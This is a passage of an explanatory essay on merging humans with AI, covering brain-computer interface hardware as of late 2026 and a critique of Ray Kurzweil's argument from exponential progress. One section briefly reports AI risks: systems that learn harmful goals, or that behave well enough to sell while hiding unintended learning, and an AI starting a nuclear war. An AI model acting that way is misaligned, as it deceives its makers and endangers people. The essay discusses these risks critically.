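# Merging Humans with AI: Inevitable Progress or Defensive Necessity?

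## What merging with AI would mean, and how far the technology has come

Merging with AI means connecting a human brain to an artificial intelligence so closely that the two work as one thinking system. Nobody has done it yet. People in the technology industry often talk about it, calling it "the Merge", and a few well-funded companies now treat it more or less openly as their long-term aim. Its supporters give two different reasons.

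The argument from progress is that intelligence has been growing for a very long time, through biological evolution and then through technology, and that joining human brains to computers is the expected and welcome next step. Its best-known proponent is Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist who works at Google. He told an audience in Palo Alto in September 2026 that the point of humans is to "go to greater frontiers, expand who we are", according to Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*.

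The other argument, the defensive one, is that AI will outgrow unaided humans, who will fall behind it or lose control of it unless they merge with it. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, founded the brain-implant company Neuralink in 2016. A year later, he said that people would need to connect their brains to technology to avoid "being left behind and being effectively useless, or like a pet" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Inside the race to put computers in the human brain*). Unlike Kurzweil's argument, this one mostly depends on AI being a threat.

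Merging with AI can mean at least five different things, though both camps talk about it as if it were one. The hardware of late 2026 makes only the weaker forms possible.

### How a brain-computer interface works

A brain-computer interface (BCI) is a device that reads signals from the brain, writes signals into it, or both. Most of today's BCIs use electrodes, which are tiny metal contacts. Neurons signal to each other with brief electrical pulses. An electrode detects these pulses if it is close enough, and a current sent through it can trigger pulses in nearby neurons.

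Neuralink's current N1 implant reads signals from the brain. It is the size of a US quarter and sits in the skull, with 64 threads, each thinner than a hair, running into the brain. The technology site Live in the Future puts the number of electrodes at 1,024, or 16 per thread. Noland Arbaugh, paralyzed from the neck down since an accident in 2016, received the first implant on January 28, 2024. According to Vance's *The Merge*, a surgeon removed a circle of Arbaugh's skull, and a robot then sewed the threads into the motor cortex, which controls voluntary movement.

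The pulses are no use without decoding software. Arbaugh's injury cut the link between his brain and his hands, but his motor cortex still becomes active when he means to move them. Silverman explains in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the software turns this activity into commands for a computer. A decoder generally needs a training session first. The user tries to follow a target on a screen, for example, while the software counts the pulses at each electrode in short slices of time. The simplest kind of decoder calculates the cursor's velocity, *v*, as a weighted sum, *v = Wr*. Here *r* is the list of pulse rates, one per electrode, and *W* is a table of weights chosen to make *v* match the user's attempted movements as closely as possible. After training, the user can move the cursor by thinking about moving. Many newer decoders use a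 neural network instead of the weighted sum.

Speech implants work in much the same way, with electrodes over or in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat. Casey Harrell has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells behind voluntary movement, and had lost the ability to talk. An implant from BrainGate, a clinical research trial, now translates his attempts to speak into a computer voice, and he can talk for twelve hours at a stretch, according to Space Daily's *A brain-computer interface has, for the first time, restored fluent everyday speech* (2026). That is a remarkable result for a device that only reads brain activity. But it decodes attempted speech, which is a set of instructions to muscles, and not Harrell's other thoughts.

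Devices that write to the nervous system also have a long history. Cochlear implants stimulate the hearing nerve, and deep brain stimulators calm the tremor of Parkinson's disease. But turning a circuit up or down is much easier than delivering content. To put a sentence into someone's head without going through the eyes or ears, an engineer would have to know which pattern of activity, across which of that person's neurons, amounts to the sentence. And when a device misreads brain activity slightly, the user sees the cursor drift and corrects for it, but they would have nothing on a screen to compare a written thought with.

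Electrodes also have physical limits, and Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take* describes the main ones. An implant usually covers a single area of the brain. It works best with its electrodes right against the neurons, but deeper electrodes damage more tissue, and scarring weakens the signal over time. Neuralink has at least considered a way around this. On November 17, 2026, it received a US patent for an interface made of living cells. Neurons grown outside the body would be laid on the surface of the cortex and grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would then read signals from these neurons, and light would send signals to them. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) notes that two of the twelve inventors founded a different company in 2021, so the idea is probably at least five years old. The patent shouldn't count as progress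 toward merger until there is a device to test.

### Five grades of merger

Arranged from the loosest connection to the closest, the things people call merger look like this:

1. Using AI through a screen. The person types or talks, then reads or listens. Everything passes through fingers, voice, eyes and ears. Kurzweil regards the smartphone as a barrier of this kind, one that slows people's access to AI.
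2. An implant that sends commands out. It reads an intended movement or an attempted word and passes it to a computer. If there is an AI at the other end, its answer still comes back on a screen or through a speaker.
3. A two-way implant. It also writes, so that an answer could arrive as a sensation or, in the ambitious versions, as something more like a thought.
4. Extra cortical layers running on remote computers. The neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain that handles perception, language and planning, would connect to an artificial counterpart in a data center. The person would think partly with the artificial layers, much as people now think with the ones they were born with.
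5. Replacement or uploading. Artificial parts take over the work of brain tissue bit by bit, or a computer runs a copy of the whole brain.

If merger means two parts working as one thinking system, then screen use and command implants fall short. A command implant helps people who can't use a keyboard control a computer, but the thinking still happens in two separate places. A two-way implant could qualify if enough information flowed through it, and extra cortical layers clearly would. Uploading arguably goes beyond merger, because it leaves no brain for the AI to merge with. It also raises the question of whether the copy is still the same person, which the other grades mostly avoid.

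When Kurzweil talks about merging with AI, he means the extra cortical layers. In a 2014 talk he described using nanotechnology to "connect our neocortex to a synthetic neocortex in the cloud". As early as 2003 he argued that nanobots, robots small enough to work among the brain's cells, would be a better way to reach the brain than surgery. Both statements appear in a press release from Subsense (2026), a startup he now advises. His books also discuss uploading, but the merger he forecasts doesn't depend on it.

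Musk is harder to classify. He usually describes his goal as a two-way implant with far more bandwidth (information carried per second) than speech or typing. His most ambitious version is a digital layer that would sit on top of the brain's existing layers and work with them, which is close to Kurzweil's picture. The device his company has put into people, however, is a command implant.

A lot of the confusion in this debate comes from switching between these grades without saying so. Vance contrasts Arbaugh with people who reach AI through chat windows, and writes that Arbaugh would have it fused into his brain. But Arbaugh's implant lets him move a cursor. To ask a chatbot something, he uses the cursor to open a chat window like everybody else, and reads the reply with his eyes. Kurzweil also switches between grades. At the Subsense event he said the aim was ultimately to merge the smartphone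 with the brain, but a phone in the head would be a two-way interface, which is much less than a second neocortex.

The meaning of "AI" also shifts. Many BCIs already use AI in the decoder, and it will do more over time. Matt Angle, the chief executive of the implant company Paradromics, told Forlini that future systems might detect that a person is hungry, infer what they want to eat, and perhaps order the food. Such software would use brain signals to predict what its user wants, as shopping sites already try to do with clicks. It wouldn't make the user any smarter, and it's not obviously a step toward person and machine becoming one thinking system.

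Sumner Norman, a neuroscientist who co-founded the startup Merge Labs, argues that restoring lost abilities and adding new ones lie on a continuum. In his view, the technology that now lets a paralyzed person control a cursor will eventually give new functions to anyone who wants them. This seems right about the hardware, since better electrodes, or whatever replaces them, will serve both purposes. But the argument is much less helpful for the rest of the problem. Researchers can train software to decode cursor movements because they know what the user is attempting, such as moving left or right. They have no comparable right answers to train on for a half-formed plan or for understanding a proof.

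### The devices in late 2026

Forlini puts Neuralink's funding at $1.3 billion, more than double that of the next-best-funded implant company, and its 2025 valuation at roughly $9.7 billion.

Published counts of people with Neuralink's implant differ largely because they reflect different dates. Oreskovic, writing in September 2026, gives roughly a dozen, which seems to be a year out of date, since Founded's *Elon Musk's Neuralink brain implant trial expands to 21 people* reports 12 participants in September 2025 and 21 a few months later. Forlini's count, published on November 21, 2026, is about 26, all with severe disabilities. On November 25 the company itself spoke of "30+ participants", so about 30 is a fair estimate.

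Neuralink gave that last number when it announced that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, had approved a pivotal trial of the implant, under the name LINK. A pivotal trial is a late-stage study meant to show whether a device is safe and effective enough to sell. People with ALS may be eligible, but Neuralink did not say how many participants it wants or how long the trial will run. Silverman stresses that the approval does not allow the company to market the implant. The FDA turned down Neuralink's first request for human tests in 2022, partly over the battery. The company has since reported no serious side effects linked to the implant, but this is its own account of a small group of people, the first of whom has had the device for less than three years.

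Synchron, Neuralink's closest American rival, avoids opening the skull. Surgeons thread its Stentrode through the jugular vein into a blood vessel in the brain, where it records neural signals. The operation is easier, but the signal is less detailed because the Stentrode has 16 electrodes to Neuralink's 1,024, and the vessel wall separates them from the neurons. Synchron's founder, Thomas Oxley, told Forlini that 15 people have the device, five more than a year earlier. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reports that a $200 million funding round is paying for a pivotal trial. Forlini judged the two companies to be about level in the regulatory process and thought Synchron might well reach the market first. The LINK approval came four days after Forlini's article, and Neuralink describes LINK as the country's first pivotal trial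 of an implantable BCI, so Neuralink appears to be slightly ahead for now.

No implant of this kind is on sale in the United States. Chad Bouton, who runs a company that makes a wearable device for stroke patients, guesses that the FDA might clear one in the next three or four years. China's medical regulator approved one in March 2026, the NEO implant from the Shanghai company Neuracle. Fudan University's *World’s First BCI for Hand Movement Approved in China* (2026) calls it the first implantable BCI in its device class to win market approval anywhere. The evidence came from 32 trial cases. NEO's only function is to read the intention to grasp and drive an air-powered glove that closes the patient's hand (Jin, *Chinese Startup Neuracle’s BCI System Is First in World to Be Cleared*, 2026). At the time of the approval, Neuracle expected the first clinical use within the year, according to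 China Daily's *Shanghai's invasive BMI medical device gets nod* (2026).

Paradromics, which aims to restore speech, began human trials in 2026, and in October the FDA let it recruit patients from across the United States, not just within a four-hour drive of a trial site. All of these are medical devices for people who have lost a function, not for healthy people who want to keep up with AI.

Two younger companies eventually want to serve healthy people, and both are trying to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. Merge Labs appeared in January 2026 with $252 million in seed funding from OpenAI, the investment firm Bain Capital, the video game executive Gabe Newell and others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is a co-founder in a personal capacity. He had written an essay about merging with machines in 2017.

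Merge plans to use ultrasound. Electrode implants go a few millimeters into the brain at most and detect only the neurons next to them, while ultrasound can reach many centimeters in and cover nearly the whole brain. Norman told Core Memory that it keeps a resolution of about a tenth of a millimeter, which is fine detail for a scan but several times the width of a typical neuron's cell body. So Merge wants to add proteins that attach to neurons and, when the cell is active, change in a way that ultrasound can detect. Ultrasound might also be able to write information to the brain, since researchers are already using it experimentally to alter brain activity.

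Much of this doesn't exist yet in usable form. The company won't say how the proteins would get into the brain. Gene therapy is the likely route, but no current gene therapy spreads widely enough through the brain, and a dose for one adult would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more. Alex Blania, another co-founder, says the work will probably take many years. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) adds that AI should help by working out what a user intends from limited and noisy signals. That would make a poor connection more useful, but software would be filling in what the connection fails to carry.

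Subsense is smaller and further behind, and has raised $27 million. It plans to send charged nanoparticles into the brain through the nose, then steer them with magnetic coils in a cap so that they stimulate neurons in chosen places or read their activity. It has not started human trials. Oreskovic reports some experiments on mice and a non-working mock-up of the cap. Kurzweil joined as an adviser in September 2026, which fits what he was saying about nanobots and surgery in 2003. His joining reflects his hopes for the technology and doesn't show that the particles will work.

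### How far each grade is from the hardware

Neuralink, Synchron and the NEO trial have together given command implants to about 75 people. The remaining steps to ordinary medical use are fairly clear: larger trials, longer follow-up and regulatory approval. It is less clear how the implants would reach healthy users, since few people with working hands would accept brain surgery to move a cursor.

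Two-way brain implants exist, but only in a rudimentary form. In June 2026 the German company Cortec reported that one patient, recovering from a stroke, had used a single implant both to receive therapeutic stimulation and to control a computer by thought. Alexander reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that the company's chief executive believes this is the first documented case of the same hardware doing both. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Caltech also have a two-way system, with about 100 electrodes on the surface of the brain. Cortec's stimulation, however, was meant to help the patient recover movement and carried no message. Other experimenters have stimulated the cortex to produce feelings of touch in a paralyzed hand and spots of light that form simple shapes. These sensations are messages, but very short ones, and none of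 the devices described here can deliver a sentence, let alone an idea.

No device yet exists for adding the extra cortical layers that Kurzweil expects in the 2030s. The human cortex has an estimated 16 billion neurons, so Neuralink's 1,024 electrodes amount to one for about every 16 million. That ratio probably overstates the gap, because nobody knows how many neurons a useful connection would need, and Harrell speaks fluently through a few hundred electrodes. If everything goes well, Merge Labs and Subsense would supply the connection to the brain, but building the artificial layers may be harder. The layers would have to exchange half-finished thoughts with a living cortex, in whatever form that particular cortex uses, and nobody has worked out what the software should learn from.

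None of these companies is working on uploading. Their devices record the activity of neurons, but a copy of a brain would also need a map of how the neurons connect.

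## The case for merger as the next stage of progress

Kurzweil knows that no device can yet do what he predicts. His confidence comes from trends in information technology. In a 2017 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he explained that he began charting these trends in 1981 to time his own inventions well. He has built an argument on them in four main books: *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), *How to Create a Mind* (2012) and *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024). His predicted dates have barely changed over that time, although some of the figures behind them have.

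### The argument premise by premise

Put together from the books and his interviews, the argument goes like this:

1. Information technologies improve exponentially, because each advance helps to produce the next. Kurzweil calls this the law of accelerating returns.
2. The trend continues a much older one. The processing of information has gone through a series of stages since the Big Bang, each of which produced the next, and the merger of human and machine intelligence is the fifth of six.
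3. AI will reach human level by 2029.
4. Human thought comes mainly from the neocortex, a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognizers that all work the same way. Its last enlargement made language and art possible.
5. In the 2030s, nanotechnology will connect the top of this hierarchy to artificial layers in the cloud.
6. The artificial layers will grow as fast as computing does, so human intelligence will have expanded about a millionfold by 2045. This expansion is what Kurzweil means by the Singularity.
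7. Growth in intelligence is good, and people who grow in this way remain human.

Without the last premise, this would only be a forecast.

The law of accelerating returns applies to information technologies, not to technology in general. In *The Singularity Is Nearer*, Kurzweil explains that computing gets exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design, as when engineers use today's chips to design tomorrow's. *The Six Epochs* (2005), the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, adds that people invest more in a technology as it becomes more cost-effective, so the rate of growth should itself rise. Kurzweil's graph of computing per dollar starts in 1939, and rougher estimates extend it back to the 1880s, long before the transistor. He therefore regards Moore's law, the steady shrinking of transistors, as one episode in a longer trend, and he expects another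 technology to take over when transistors can't shrink any further.

People tend to underestimate exponential growth, and one of Kurzweil's favorite examples is the Human Genome Project. Seven years in, researchers had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics concluded that the rest would take centuries. Kurzweil reasoned that 1 percent is only seven doublings away from 100 percent. The total was doubling every year, and the project finished seven years later. But his calculation relied on the genome's known length, and there is no comparable way to measure what percentage of a connection between a cortex and a data center is complete.

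The argument uses the six epochs to present merger as the next step in a long progression. Atoms and molecules held information in the first epoch, DNA in the second and brains in the third. In the fourth, humans used their brains and thumbs to make technology that also stores and processes information. In the fifth, humans merge with AI. In the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe and turns ordinary matter into "computronium", matter organized to compute as densely as possible.

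To show that the pace of change has been quickening all along, Kurzweil takes milestones such as the first cells, the first mammals, writing and the personal computer. He plots how long ago each one happened against how long the next took to arrive, using logarithmic scales for both, and the points fall close to a straight line. He got much the same line from fifteen lists, including ones from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan, so he didn't simply pick milestones that suited him. But anyone who compiles such a list knows more about the recent past and divides it more finely. If the entries thin out steadily with distance, they give a line like this even when the real pace of events hasn't changed. Also, only four of Kurzweil's epochs have happened, and calling merger "the fifth" is not evidence that it will happen.

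Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029 since his 1999 book. His test is a strict version of the Turing test, in which judges exchange text messages with an AI and with people and try to tell which is which. The date once looked like a wild guess, and a 2018 survey of AI experts pointed to about 2060. By May 2022, the forecast on Metaculus matched Kurzweil's, and it later moved to as early as 2026, so his date now looks cautious if anything. But he told Big Think that the fifth epoch also requires nanotechnology to put that intelligence inside people's bodies and brains, and the nanotechnology is much further behind.

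Support for the last premise is partly spiritual. Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that evolution makes things more complicated, knowledgeable, creative and beautiful. Religions describe God as unlimited in these qualities, so he thinks evolution brings humans closer to God. He also defines humans as the species that changes itself and goes beyond its limits, which would make merger about the most human thing a person could do. I don't think many people who are uneasy about merger would accept that definition. Evolution also has no general tendency toward complexity. Many parasites have become simpler than their ancestors, and most living things are still microbes.

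Kurzweil also makes a more practical argument, that AI could help overcome poverty, disease and environmental damage, so there is a moral imperative to continue developing it. This is a strong argument for AI, but people would get most of those benefits whether or not they merged with it. The benefit specific to merger is richer thought and expression. In a passage quoted on Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, Kurzweil imagines art that puts a character's raw, nonverbal thoughts directly into the audience's brains.

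### The arithmetic behind 2045

According to Kurzweil, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing when he was writing his 2024 book as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is about 13.5 doublings. He gives the doubling time as about sixteen months, so they would take about 18 years, which is consistent with the period from 2005 to 2023.

A millionfold gain in computing per dollar takes about 20 doublings, or just under 27 years. That gives a date of 2032 counting from 2005, or about 2050 counting from 2023. Neither date matches Kurzweil's 2045 because his millionfold expansion compares the artificial part of a person's mind with the biological part, while these calculations compare the price of computing in different years.

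For this he needs an estimate of how much computing a brain does. In another passage on Goodreads, he puts it at about 10^14 computations per second, at the level of neurons. In 2023, $1,000 of hardware could do 130 trillion per second, or 1.3 brains' worth. If the doubling time stays at sixteen months, the number of brains' worth that $1,000 buys *t* years after 2023 is

*B(t)* = 1.3 × 2^(0.75*t*)

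because there are 0.75 doublings in a year. This gives:

| Year | Brains' worth of computing for $1,000 (2023 dollars) |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 |
| 2029 | about 30 |
| 2035 | about 670 |
| 2045 | about 120,000 |
| 2049 | about 1 million |
| 2053 | about 7.7 million |

Kurzweil's own figure for 2053 is about 7 million, which is close. On this trend, $1,000 would buy well under a million brains' worth of computation in 2045, but about $8,300 would be enough. A larger budget can make up for a few years of progress, so the exact date matters little. The estimate of the brain's computing capacity matters more. In 2005 Kurzweil used a more conservative 10^16 computations per second, which would delay every row of the table by about nine years.

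The change in the doubling time is more awkward for him. In 2005, he wrote in *The Six Epochs* that the price-performance of information technology was doubling about every year, and that the growth rate was itself increasing. Eighteen yearly doublings between 2005 and 2023 would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 262,000. By his later figure, the real gain was about 23 times smaller. Growth was still exponential and extremely fast, but slower than the rate he gave in 2005. He has kept the 2045 date, although by then the slower rate would yield about a thousand times less computing per dollar than yearly doubling.

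A merger also requires more than cheap computing. The artificial layers need training, and Kurzweil accepts in Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain* that a simulated neocortex has to be educated. They also need a link to the brain, which he expects nanorobots the size of blood cells to provide by about 2035. Computing has more than eighty years of price data, but nobody has made a nanorobot of this kind, so there is no comparable trend for predicting when one will arrive.

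Then there is the step from a million times the computing to a million times the intelligence. Computer engineers know part of the difficulty as Amdahl's law. Suppose that a fraction *f* of a task has to run on the slow part of a system, while the rest runs *N* times faster than before. The whole task then speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*N*)

Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a person's thinking still has to pass through living neurons, that person can think at most ten times as fast, however much computing power is added. The extra computing might still let them take on bigger problems. Kurzweil expects the biological share to shrink, with thinking largely nonbiological by the late 2030s. That would raise the speed limit, but only because the brain would do very little of the thinking.

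### Whether more neocortex would bring a new kind of thought

Kurzweil expects merger to do much more than speed up thinking. He believes that extra layers of neocortex would make new kinds of thought possible, as far beyond us today as music is beyond other animals. This prediction depends on the theory of the brain he presents in *How to Create a Mind*.

In that theory, the basic unit of the neocortex is a module of about 100 neurons that learns to recognize one pattern. Modules low in the hierarchy respond to simple things, such as the strokes of a letter. When enough of a letter's strokes are present, the module for that letter fires and sends a signal up to modules for words. The hierarchy continues up to abstractions such as irony. Signals also travel down. After the letters T, A, B and L, the module for "table" sends the module for E a signal that its letter is probably next.

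Kurzweil holds that every module runs the same algorithm, whether it deals with vision, language or planning. In O'Keefe's (2013) interview, *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, he acknowledged that this goes against the spirit of much of neuroscience. If he is right, though, engineers could create new abilities by adding more of the same modules at the top, without inventing a new kind of thought. A person with a hard problem could borrow a billion or even 10 billion recognizers for a few seconds. Evolution couldn't keep enlarging the skull without making birth impossible, but a data center has no such limit. Kurzweil told the writer Martin Ford, in Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, that connecting the brain to these added modules would be the most important use of medical nanorobots.

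Evidence suggests that different parts of the cortex have a lot in common. When researchers rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, that part developed cells that respond to the orientation of lines, like those in the visual cortex. In people blind from an early age, the visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille. Artificial neural networks have also gained many new abilities as developers enlarged them, without needing a different design for each ability. The psychologist Gary Marcus objected in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that engineers had already built plenty of hierarchical pattern recognizers and that none worked well outside narrow tasks, but deep learning has since overcome that limitation.

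The criticism from neuroscience is harder to answer. The idea of a repeating module goes back to Vernon Mountcastle, who found in the 1950s that cells in the same vertical column of cortex tend to respond to the same kind of input. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams reviewed fifty years of research on these columns in *The cortical column: a structure without a function* (2005) and concluded that they may have no purpose. Some species have columns of cells that favor one eye and others don't, but no one has been able to trace any difference in eyesight to them. The cortex is also less uniform than the theory suggests. Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex* (2008) that the number of neurons under a square millimeter of cortex varies threefold among primate species. Kurzweil's 300 million modules of 100 neurons would also need 30 billion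 neurons, nearly twice as many as the human cortex has.

None of this rules out a common algorithm, but Kurzweil's argument also requires extra cortex to have caused the leap to language and art, and here his account of human evolution is shaky. He told O'Keefe that the last enlargement came when *Homo sapiens* evolved, about 300,000 years ago. At the Council on Foreign Relations and in the 2024 book, he puts it at 2 million years ago. If the earlier date is right, the new cortex was in place for well over a million years before anyone is known to have painted a cave. His own chart of milestones puts art long after the first members of the genus *Homo*.

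Other species are also a problem for the theory. Neanderthals had brains at least as large as those of modern humans but left far less art. Heidi Mortensen and colleagues, in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014), estimated that the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, more than even Kurzweil's figure for humans. Yet as far as anyone knows, pilot whales have nothing like human language. So a large neocortex was probably necessary for language and art, but it wasn't sufficient. How the neurons connect also mattered, and culture probably did too, because it let people build on what others had learned.

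Kurzweil usually calls the extra cortex an "enabling factor", which is a fair description. His prediction that the next leap will "likely be similar" is much bolder, since it generalizes from a single case. The conditions would also differ. A child's cortex develops as a whole over many years, with its higher areas learning alongside the lower ones. An adult would be adding artificial layers to a brain that had already organized itself without them. The brain and the new layers might learn to work together, but nothing in human evolution shows that they would.

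### Cubic inches and dollars

Kurzweil argues that technology moves much faster than biology. In the 2024 book, he writes that evolution added roughly one cubic inch of brain matter every 100,000 years, while the price-performance of computing doubles about every sixteen months.

Kurzweil measures brain growth here as a fixed amount, a cubic inch per 100,000 years, but computing growth as a doubling time. Human ancestors' brains roughly doubled in volume over the last 2 million years, while computing doubles every sixteen months. His point still holds, because computing doubles about 1.5 million times faster.

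A harder objection to answer is that the comparison sets a size, brain volume, against the price of computing. Cheaper computing makes bigger and better AI systems possible, but it doesn't show how much more intelligent they are. Brain volume is also a poor measure of intelligence, as the pilot whale suggests. Kurzweil wrote in *The Six Epochs* that neither brain size nor computer capacity alone determines intelligence, but he left out this caveat when he repeated the comparison in 2024.

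Larger brains spread only when their benefits outweighed their drawbacks. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a large head makes birth dangerous. The slow growth of brains therefore doesn't mean that evolution was directed toward larger ones and limited to adding a cubic inch at a time.

Still, machines are clearly improving much faster than brains. That alone is no reason to expect the two to merge. It fits equally well with a future in which machines leave humans behind, which is what worries people who want merger as a defense.

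### How Kurzweil treats the risks of AI

Kurzweil has written about the dangers of advanced technology since the 1990s, but he rarely presents merger as the way to avoid them. In 2014, he responded to Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI with an essay in TIME that didn't mention implants. He argued mainly that a billion or two people already had AI in their hands, so no single group controlled it, and that violence had declined greatly over the centuries. For safety, he looked to ethical guidelines, a clearly defined mission for each AI program, encrypted safeguards against unauthorized use and, above all, better government and social institutions.

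His model was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms. He wrote that there had been no significant problems in the 39 years since. That is slightly too optimistic, because an 18-year-old, Jesse Gelsinger, died in a gene therapy trial in 1999. Biotechnology's record is still good overall. The comparison with AI is the bigger weakness, because the biologists were a fairly small group who could agree to pause certain experiments, while AI companies and governments are competing for enormous economic and military advantages.

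By 2024 Kurzweil was giving the dangers more weight. In the introduction to *The Singularity is Nearer*, he writes, "If we fail, our very survival is in question," and a few pages later predicts that AI will become "an extension of ourselves" and not a competitor. The book's chapter "Peril" covers nuclear weapons, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and AI. According to a 2025 review for the Cato Institute, it describes three risks from AI: people may deliberately use it to cause harm, its makers may give it instructions that don't match what they want (outer misalignment), or it may learn harmful ways of reaching its goal (inner misalignment). For guidance, Kurzweil turns to the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference he attended. The reviewer complains that he ignores the possibility of an advanced AI starting a nuclear war itself.

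In *The Promise and Peril of AI* (2024), an essay adapted from the book, Kurzweil connects these risks with merger. Many proposals for safe AI require a human to stay in control, but for Kurzweil, merger makes this safeguard harder to define. He asks what "human" will mean in the 2030s, when he expects brain-computer interfaces to add a nonbiological part to people's own decision-making. He calls the distinction between humans and AI unstable and concludes that it would be better to focus on making AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's well-being.

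Kurzweil's hopeful argument that AI "will *be* us" is mainly about economics, not implants. He expects AI to reflect human values because it comes out of an economy in which people build products to solve human problems and companies have strong incentives to make those products beneficial. Markets do punish some failures, especially ones that customers notice, but they help much less with inner misalignment, where a system behaves well enough to sell but has learned something its makers didn't intend. Kurzweil also weakens his own argument by warning in the same essay that military powers will have strong incentives to race for superintelligence and may neglect safety as they do.

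Kurzweil ends up "cautiously optimistic". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential risks from AI, presents him as much more optimistic than Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularized the idea of the Singularity. Vinge warned in 1993 that it might lead to the physical extinction of the human race. But Kurzweil doesn't believe that higher intelligence makes people good. He writes that the new technologies will enhance people's intelligence whatever their values are, and he wants AI's powers spread widely so that its effects reflect the values of humanity as a whole.

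Kurzweil's timetable is another reason merger can't do much for safety at first. He expects human-level AI by 2029 and the connection to the cloud around 2035, and writes that people will build the connection with the help of superhuman AI. That leaves about six years in which very powerful AI exists and nobody has merged with it. If that AI turns out to be dangerous in those years, people will have to rely on alignment and institutions, in which he has put his hopes since 2014.

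## Whether merger is inevitable

Kurzweil often writes as if the only open questions about merger were when it will come and how well people will handle it. In 2000 the computer scientist Bill Joy proposed giving up some lines of research in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because they were too dangerous. In his reply, Kurzweil (2000) argued that these developments were inevitable and that people should steer them with ethical guidelines and oversight. Another of his essays, listed in the Kurzweil Library, has "near-term inevitability" in its title.

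### What "inevitable" could mean

The boldest claim is that merger will happen whatever anyone does. Kurzweil sometimes sounds as if he believes this. At the Council on Foreign Relations he pointed out that the world wars did not affect his curves, and said the trend "kind of has a mind of its own". *The Singularity Is Near* compares technology to a gas, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but physicists can predict the behavior of the whole. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because people, unlike molecules, can respond to a prediction by agreeing to do something else. Kurzweil also can't consistently hold that merger is inevitable, because he thinks humanity might not survive the transition. And he talks of a moral imperative to continue progress, which nobody would need if progress were going to continue regardless.

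A more cautious claim is that merger will happen unless civilization collapses or some power takes control of the whole world. This seems to be Kurzweil's considered position. In 2005 he wrote that the forces behind technical progress would keep growing "absent a worldwide totalitarian state".

A still weaker claim is that someone will merge with AI, though not everyone. One rich volunteer or one army would be enough to make this true. "Inevitable" may also just be a strong word for "likely". On this reading, what companies, patients and governments now want is leading toward merger, but a change in laws, prices or tastes could still prevent it.

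Kurzweil's version of the progress argument requires that merger will happen unless civilization collapses, and that most people will take part. His fifth epoch is a stage in the history of human intelligence, and a few merged people wouldn't amount to such a stage, just as twelve people walking on the Moon didn't make humans a species that lives in space. A more modest version could claim only that merger is likely, but then people would still have a choice about it and would need reasons to choose it.

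### Interfaces don't follow the curve of computing

Kurzweil's confidence rests on the law of accelerating returns, which he applies to the brain as well as to computers. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he wrote that the amount of data being gathered on the brain was doubling every year. Much of that data comes from scans, though, which don't connect the brain to a computer. A better measure of progress toward an interface is how many individual neurons a device can record at once.

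The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording published the standard estimate of how quickly neural recording has improved in 2011. Musacchio (2026) explains in *Revisiting the Moore's law of Neuroscience, 15 years later* that they collected 56 studies going back to the 1950s and found that the largest number of neurons recorded at once had doubled about every 7.4 years. Stevenson and Kording treated this as a regularity that depended on continued invention, not as a law of nature. They also correctly forecast recordings of about 1,000 neurons within 15 years. Researchers now routinely record hundreds or thousands of neurons in animals with Neuropixels, thin silicon probes covered in tiny electrodes.

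Progress may have become faster since then. Stevenson later shortened the estimated doubling time to six years. *Accelerating progress in brain recording tech* (2021), a post on the neuroscience blog xcorr, used a newer set of studies from Urai, Doiron and colleagues' *Large-scale neural recordings call for new insights to link brain and behavior* (2021). One statistical model gave a doubling time of 4.5 years, and another, which allowed the growth rate to rise, gave 3.6 years. Stevenson repeated the analysis with slightly different models and got between 4.5 and 5.6 years.

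Stevenson Lab's *Tracking Advances in Neural Recording*, a running count of new studies, and *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2026) still give a doubling time of about seven years, but recent records fit the shorter figures better. *Physical principles for scalable neural recording* (Marblestone and colleagues, 2013) reported that an array of electrodes could record about 250 neurons. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) puts the number at several thousand by 2025, which is about four doublings in twelve years.

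Light-based methods are improving faster. Researchers give an animal's neurons a protein that glows when the cell is active, then watch the glow through a microscope. xcorr estimated that the number of neurons recorded this way doubles in a little under two years. Zanichelli and colleagues combined all methods into one measure, the number of neurons multiplied by how often a device samples each one, up to 200 times a second. This measure has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling about every 2.6 years.

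| What is growing | Doubling time | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar (Kurzweil) | 16 months | about 33,000 times |
| Neurons recorded with light (xcorr) | just under 2 years | a little over 1,000 times |
| Neurons × sampling rate, all methods (Zanichelli and colleagues) | about 2.6 years | about 225 times |
| Neurons recorded with electrodes, fastest estimate (xcorr) | 3.6 years | about 47 times |
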